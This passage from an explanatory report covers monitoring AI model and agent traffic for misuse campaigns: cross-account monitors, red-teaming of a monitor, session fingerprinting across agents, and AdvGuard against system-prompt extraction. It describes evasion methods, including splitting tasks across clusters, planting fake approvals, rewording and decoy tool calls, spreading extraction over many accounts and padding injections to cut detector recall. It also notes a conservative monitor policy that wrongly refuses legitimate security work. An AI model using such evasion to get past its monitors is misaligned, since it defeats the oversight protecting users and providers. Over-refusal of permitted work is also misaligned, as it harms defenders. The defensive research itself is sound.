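Comparing accounts helped at both levels, but the ordinary monitor did better than one might expect against an attack designed to evade it. This is probably because a campaign consists of many conversations, and the monitor has a chance to flag each one. The attacker has to make every fragment look harmless, which is hard for some parts of a cyberattack.

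The new monitor also caught campaigns earlier. At a hundred to one, it caught 85.0% of campaigns and needed 25.4 harmful steps by the team's measure of delay. The ordinary monitor needed 37.2 steps at a setting that caught 68.3%. The reduction of about 30% matters because the last steps of an intrusion usually do the most damage, but an attacker who gets through 25 steps may already have learned a good deal about the target.

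Even at a hundred to one, the share of attacks is much higher than a provider would normally expect. The team found that the advantage persisted but narrowed as the benign background grew very large, so the figures in the table probably overstate how well the monitor would perform in practice.

### Four hundred refusals

With a false positive rate of 1.47%, a monitor would refuse about 400 of 27,200 benign conversations. If benign conversations outnumbered attacks by a hundred to one, the same traffic would include 272 attack conversations. Even if the monitor flagged all of them, about 60% of its flags would be on benign conversations.

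The general formula for the share of flags that are correct is

r / (r + B × f),

where B is the number of benign conversations for each attack conversation, f the false positive rate and r the share of attack conversations that the monitor flags. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 belongs to an attack. With f at 1.47% and r at its maximum of one, only about one flag in 1,500 would be correct. A provider with 10 million conversations a day would refuse about 147,000 of them by mistake.

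A provider can improve these odds by first filtering out traffic unrelated to security. If the filter removes 99% of benign conversations and no attacks, B falls from 100,000 to 1,000, and about one flag in 16 is correct. However, f may rise, because legitimate security work looks more like an attack than a recipe request does.

To catch 85% of campaigns, a monitor that compares accounts would wrongly refuse about 1,170 of 27,200 benign conversations, less than half the roughly 2,450 that the ordinary monitor would refuse. Even 1,170 is too many for a provider to refuse automatically without some means of appeal.

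The people refused would often be those who protect computer systems. The team warns in the second model's instructions that its policy is deliberately conservative and can block legitimate defensive work. When a company announces a serious software flaw, thousands of administrators may ask similar questions on the same day. If the second model mistakes these questions for a campaign, it could refuse many of them at once, whereas an ordinary monitor would judge each conversation separately.

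### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user identities. They could see the monitor's suspicion scores and the clusters it assigned their requests to, which a real attacker normally could not see.

The team found two main weaknesses. An attack could be split between neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long, which caused false positives. In response, they let a request belong to several related clusters and changed how the monitor selects stored evidence.

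The team had designed the monitor for divided tasks, but in the exercise it unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks too. People who develop a jailbreak try many variants, and these were similar enough to fall into the same clusters even when the user identity changed. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

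In the final results, the monitor caught all 29 sessions in which the attacker divided a task within one conversation. With so few sessions, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. In another 644 sessions, the testers tried to deceive the second model with planted text, such as fake approvals. The monitor caught 528 of these, or 82%. It missed the other 116, which shows that a monitor built on a language model is vulnerable to prompt injection, like any other model that reads untrusted text.

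Sabolić, Basani and colleagues reported in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (November 2026) that the design largely stopped two standard iterative attacks, but that attackers who adapted to it got through.

### What carries over to a deployer's agent

The red-team result is useful against software that sends thousands of variants in search of a working injection, because no honest customer would write anything like them. The method doesn't depend on knowing who sent a request, so a provider could group the variants even if they arrived through fifty different shops, unless the attacker practises on a downloaded model.

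The method is much less useful against someone who lies in ordinary language. Suppose an attacker uses 500 customer accounts to tell the refund agent that a kettle arrived broken. The provider would find a large cluster of complaints about damaged goods, nearly all of them genuine, and couldn't identify the false ones from the text. The people who took over Instagram accounts likewise made requests that any locked-out user might make. To catch such attacks, the shop has to compare claims with its own orders, and Meta had to compare email addresses.

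With indirect injection, the user's messages are harmless, so a monitor would also have to examine what the agent reads and does. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated conversations. On prompt injections, monitors that evaluated the content of a conversation had an AUC of 0.52, hardly better than guessing, while those that evaluated the agent's actions reached 0.99.

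Content can still help a provider find a campaign, despite the low figure. In the benchmark's harmless conversations, the agent had also received the injection but had refused to follow it. A monitor that recognised the malicious text would therefore have flagged both harmful and harmless conversations and scored badly. But refused attempts are valuable evidence of a campaign, especially if the same text appears in the conversations of many unrelated users.

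A provider would still struggle to protect the first victim. Pramod and colleagues counted the messages between an agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the attacker's goal. The median was ten messages for tasks divided within a conversation and two for injections. A monitor that needs several similar cases before it flags an attack could at best protect later victims.

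### Whom a provider can block

When a monitor identifies an attacker on a deployer's agent, the provider can block that person alone only if it can tell the deployer's customers apart. OpenAI partly solves this for suspicious cybersecurity activity by letting deployers attach a separate safety identifier to each user's requests. OpenAI may then suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, the deployer's whole organisation may temporarily lose access to the affected models. If the shop had not set up identifiers, one attacker could leave all its customers without a refund agent.

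OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends identifiers but does not require them. It advises deployers to hash the username or email address, which means replacing it with a code that cannot easily be turned back into the original. This hides the name but still lets OpenAI connect everything a person does through that deployer. If two businesses hash the same email address in the same way, they get the same code, which would let a provider follow an attacker or an innocent customer from one business to the other. A deployer can prevent this by adding its own secret before hashing, but this also makes attacks across businesses harder to connect.

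A monitor that compares accounts raises a larger privacy problem because it has to store parts of customers' conversations, and the second model reads one customer's text while deciding about another's. Some businesses pay for an arrangement under which the provider keeps no data, which is hard to reconcile with this kind of monitor. OpenAI has separate safeguard rules for these customers.

Investigating an alarm can expose the private information of people who have done nothing wrong. In its distillation cases, Anthropic found names, email addresses, company data and working passwords in requests that other AI companies had passed to Claude. Many of the people who wrote those requests thought they were using another company's model and could not have known that Anthropic would receive their text.

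A provider could limit the intrusion by storing less data, deleting it sooner or letting staff read conversations only after the second model has raised an alarm. But with less history to compare, the monitor may miss a slow campaign, and a model that nobody checks will wrongly refuse more requests.

The response to an alarm matters as much as its accuracy. Anthropic asks some suspicious customers to verify their identity and bans those who fail to do so. Innocent customers can therefore continue, but they must hand over more personal information. A permanent block is harder to correct. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, guidance written for GPT-5, says the company cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, and that blocks work only if the deployer prevents blocked users from opening new accounts. If OpenAI blocked a customer by mistake, the customer would need a new identifier from the shop,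 which would have to tell them apart from an attacker asking for the same thing.

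## Linking suspicious sessions across an organisation's agents

A company that deploys several agents can look for campaigns itself instead of relying on its model provider. Suppose the shop has added an assistant that sorts staff email and another that orders stock, and a different team manages each of its three agents. An attacker sends all three reworded versions of the same injection. Each agent's filter flags one session, and each team closes its own case without learning that the cases are linked, unless someone compares them.

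### What a gateway records

The shop could compare the sessions if all its agents' traffic passed through one gateway, software that companies use to keep logs and enforce quotas and access rules. For each session, a gateway can record the prompt and, for every tool call, the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how much data it carried and when it happened.

In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (July 2026), Park, Choi and colleagues tested whether such records can show that two sessions come from the same attacker. Their method scores how alike the sessions are, using the agents' behaviour as well as the text, but doesn't decide whether either session is an attack. The provider's monitor in the previous section grouped requests by topic instead.

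### How the score works

The software first turns each session into three fingerprints, each a long list of numbers:

- **Tool use:** how often each tool call, and each run of two or three calls, occurs, and whether the calls succeeded. The fingerprint also includes which tool the agent tried after an error.
- **Timing:** the number of calls, the gaps between them, the length of the session and the amount of data.
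- **Writing style:** how often each string of three to five characters occurs in the prompt, which captures punctuation, word endings and favourite phrases.

It then calculates the similarity of each kind of fingerprint, which is 1 if two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. The final score is a weighted sum:

K = 0.6 × tool use + 0 × timing + 0.4 × writing style.

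Two sessions with similarities of 0.9 for tool use, 0.2 for timing and 0.5 for style would therefore score 0.74.

To choose the weights, Park and colleagues tried every combination in steps of 0.1 on sessions whose campaigns they knew, and kept the one that grouped the sessions best. It gave timing no weight because timing added more noise than information. Weighting all three fingerprints equally worked worse than using tool use and style alone. But the test software generated the delays itself, so the data lacked the queues and retries of a real system, and timing might still be useful in a company's own logs.

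### What an AUC of 0.82 means here

The benchmark consists of 2,000 constructed sessions, of which 70% are harmless, 15% are isolated attacks and 15% belong to campaigns. Language models wrote the attacks while playing invented attackers, each with a goal, preferred tools and a writing style.

The method reached a pairwise AUC of 0.82, meaning that 82% of the time it scores a pair of sessions from the same campaign higher than a pair from two different campaigns. This figure excludes harmless sessions, so it measures how well the method tells attackers apart but not how well it finds them in ordinary traffic.

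Park and colleagues also adapted detectors that judge one session at a time, treating two sessions as related if they received similar suspicion scores. Their AUC was only 0.51 to 0.52, which is unsurprising because two unrelated attacks can look equally suspicious. Language models asked to group the sessions did no better, but they received only 50 at a time, so if the sessions were in random order, two from the same campaign would share a batch only about 2.5% of the time. Simpler methods did better. Comparing only the order of tool calls gave an AUC of 0.78, and weighting tool use and style equally gave 0.83, so fitting the weights brought no gain.

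Part of the result reflects how the team built the data, because each invented attacker normally kept to one style. In a separate test with 120 sessions, each attacker used two styles that other attackers also used. The method had to rate two sessions by one attacker in different styles as a closer match than two sessions by different attackers in the same style, and its AUC fell to 0.60. Writing style alone scored 0.27, worse than guessing, because it linked sessions from different attackers, while tool use alone scored 0.69. In the main benchmark, the AUC also fell to 0.60 among attacks of the same type, so the method partly recognises the type of attack instead of the attacker.

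Two unrelated attackers could look like one person if they use the same model to write their injections. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the software behind attacks, relies on differences in how models word and organise text, which it calls a model's "accent". With indirect injection, the attacker's text arrives in a document and an innocent user writes the prompt, so the style fingerprint may describe the user instead of the attacker.

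Attackers can also try to make their sessions look different from one another. When the invented attackers reworded their prompts, varied their delays and reordered their tool calls, the AUC fell only from 0.816 to 0.807. In earlier internal runs mentioned in an appendix, heavier rewording and decoy tool calls reduced it to 0.68. Unlike the testers of the provider's monitor, no attacker in the study could see the scores and adjust to them. The AUC was also lower, between 0.66 and 0.71, on scripted sessions run in two real agent frameworks.

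The sessions in a campaign may not resemble each other. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who has an agent list files in one session, read a configuration file in the next, summarise the passwords in a third and send out a "report" in a fourth. These sessions have different tasks and may use different tools. To link them, the gateway would have to track the data, for instance by checking whether a password that appeared in one session leaves the company in another.

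### Half a million pairs

When software compares every session with every other, even a small error rate can produce far more false links than true ones. A set of 1,000 sessions contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and a campaign of ten sessions accounts for 45 of them. If the method wrongly links 1% of the unrelated pairs, it produces about 5,000 false links. Even if it also found all 45 true links, fewer than one in 100 of its links would be correct.

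A method with an AUC of 0.82 and a false-link rate of 1% would find only about seven of the 45 true links (15%) if the scores of related and unrelated pairs followed bell curves of equal width.

The benchmark shows the same problem. Its 2,000 sessions form 1,999,000 pairs, and in 1,728 of these both sessions come from the same campaign. Only two of the 20 highest-scoring pairs and five of the top 100 were correct. Picking 20 pairs at random would usually find none, so the ranking is better than chance. An analyst who checks the top 20 wastes time on 18 of them but may uncover a campaign through the other two.

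Automatically blocking every linked session would do much more damage. With 5,000 false links among 1,000 sessions, each session has about ten on average, so nearly all of them would be blocked.

The shop could instead act only on groups in which every session is linked to every other. If false links occurred independently, 1,000 unrelated sessions would have only about a 4% chance of containing such a group of four. But harmless sessions often resemble each other. If thirty employees ask the email assistant every morning to summarise overnight complaints, their sessions will use the same tools and much the same words. Park and colleagues found that recurring harmless work formed its own clusters, and they advise against blocking sessions based on clusters alone.

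They recommend filtering out the sessions that aren't suspicious and comparing only the rest. This helps a great deal because halving the number of sessions cuts the number of pairs to about a quarter. The table is based on an assumed campaign of ten sessions among 1,000, a false-link rate of 1% and a method that finds every true link.

| Sessions compared | From the campaign | True links | False links | Links that are right |
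|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10 | 45 | 4,995 | 0.9% |
| 198 left by a weak filter | 8 | 28 | 195 | 13% |
| 50 left by a strong filter | 10 | 45 | 12 | 79% |

The weak filter is based on a detector that Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. The detector reads records of tool calls. Despite an AUC of 0.88, it caught 77% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. If 2% of sessions were attacked, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. The false-link rate may also rise after filtering, since suspicious sessions tend to look alike.

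A company can't assume that a filter will work as well on its own agents as it did in a test. When Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark and tried them on recorded AgentDojo sessions, none did better than guessing. Attackers can also influence the records. Adding 1,200 characters to the text an attacker had planted in a tool result cut one detector's recall from 77% to 3%, although the team didn't check whether the longer injections would still deceive an agent.

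### Repeated questions within one session

If an attacker makes many attempts in one session, the defender doesn't need to link sessions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) presents AdvGuard, a monitor for attackers who try to extract an application's system prompt. A leaked prompt can help with a later attack. The refund agent's prompt, for instance, might reveal that claims under £40 need no photograph.

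AdvGuard checks the user's questions in three stages before they reach the model:

1. A small language model trained on extraction attempts scores each question, and AdvGuard blocks those that score above 0.8.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining question to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. It adds up the similarities in each connected group and uses a statistical test to pick out groups with an unusually high total.
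3. A neural network examines how the questions in those groups are connected. An honest user who keeps revising an essay can produce as high a total as an attacker, but the links may form a different pattern, such as a chain instead of a star. If the network classifies the group as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

Nayan and colleagues mixed attack questions with nine times as many harmless ones. AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attack questions and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. Against one automated attack tool, two existing filters that judge each question separately caught only about 35% and 71%. Much of AdvGuard's advantage came from using the history. In tests with ordinary conversations mixed in, its first stage alone caught 69% of attack questions, and adding the second raised this to 100%. The third stage mainly reduced false positives,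 from 6.7% to 3.2% in the hardest set of conversations.

The team also ran two attack tools that adapt to the model's answers. Without a defence, the tools recovered the exact system prompt in 73% to 95% of cases, depending on the tool and model. With AdvGuard, they recovered it in at most 1%. PromptKeeper, an existing defence that checks the model's answers for leaks and replaces suspicious ones, did equally well by this measure. All four models in this test were open, including GPT-2 from 2019, so the leakage figures are a poor guide to current commercial models.

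The second and third stages start only when a group contains 30 questions, so up to 29 related questions can reach the model if the first stage doesn't stop them. Those 29 questions weren't enough for the two attack tools, but a better attacker might need fewer. A shop's customer would also rarely send 30 messages, whereas each conversational test stream contained more than 8,000.

AdvGuard keeps a separate history for each session, and Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who work through several accounts. An attacker with ten accounts could get 290 related questions past the first stage without triggering the other two. The team argues, plausibly but without testing it, that dividing the work makes extraction less efficient. They also exclude attacks that arrive through documents or tools, because AdvGuard reads only the user's questions.

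### What to log and who should respond

A company can look for more direct signs of an attack than similar sessions. In their February paper on system-level threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues match types of attack with records that could reveal them. The following apply most directly to campaigns:

| What to look for in the logs | What it may indicate |
|---|---|
| Many tool calls from one prompt | An attempt to run up costs |
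| Near-copies of a request that the agent refused | A search for wording that works |
| Use that repeatedly stops just below a quota | An attacker who has worked out the limit |
| Tool arguments far outside the usual range | A fraudulent payment or bulk email |
| A user with few permissions whose request triggers a powerful tool | Misuse of the agent's own permissions |
| Actions that staff quickly reverse | Automation that is failing or under attack |

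None of these signs proves an attack. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that failed tool calls are also worth recording. The article points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failures may reveal it early, unless the attacker has practised elsewhere.

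Detailed logs can themselves expose sensitive data. Zhang and colleagues describe an LLM travel agent that books a flight correctly while its logging system stores the customer's card number and security code in readable form. They recommend masking such details before storage and monitoring who opens the logs.

Removing the prompts would protect privacy better but make sessions harder to compare. In Park and colleagues' benchmark, removing them lowered the AUC only from 0.82 to 0.78, but in tests with the two real frameworks the AUC fell to between 0.56 and 0.58. A company can store fingerprints instead of prompts, but these may still reveal a person's writing habits. Park and colleagues therefore advise restricting access and deleting the fingerprints of harmless sessions first.

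Zhang and colleagues propose responding to alarms the way security teams already respond to attacks on company computers. The team discards false alarms, ranks the rest by severity and traces each incident back to its cause. It can then contain the damage, for example by switching off a tool or filtering certain requests.

Government advice also favours using existing security teams and procedures. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from five countries, including the US, published joint guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). According to the security association ASIS, the guidance recommends handling agents within established security frameworks, including continuous monitoring and incident response. It also warns that agents can obscure what caused an action, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible.

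In the shop, the security team could trace a suspicious refund to a particular session, but it would have to ask the refund desk whether the customer was owed the money, and asking takes time. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites one large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. A team with that many false alarms can't investigate each one carefully.

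### Why monitoring cannot replace prevention

In a position paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that a lack of monitoring, more than limited model capability, is the main barrier to trustworthy deployment. In their view, testing before release covers only the attacks that testers thought of, filters judge one step at a time, and no amount of training makes a model perfect. They conclude that companies should expect agents to be compromised and prepare to detect it. The paper does not test this approach.

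If a company should expect compromise, it also has good reason to limit what a compromised agent can do. David C, who thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, puts most emphasis on fixed rules outside the model that restrict its actions. David C adds that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

One such rule is that an agent reading somebody's text should have only that person's permissions. David C takes it from an online exchange between Simon Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the refund agent could request a refund but not approve one while reading a customer's attachment. An injection in the attachment might still mislead the model, but the agent would not have permission to authorise a payment.

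A monitor often acts too late to prevent harm. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors score sessions that have already finished, and Park and colleagues' method needs at least two sessions to compare. By then the agent may have sent the money or deleted the files. Datadog's alert during the hackerbot-claw campaign took only 33 seconds, but the attacker's command had already run.

Logs can reveal gaps in fixed rules, such as the missing check in Meta's recovery tool. Rules also can't prevent every loss. If the shop wants its agent to refund kettles reported as broken without an inspection, it will pay some false claims, and it has to compare claims to discover that 500 customers have sent the same photograph.
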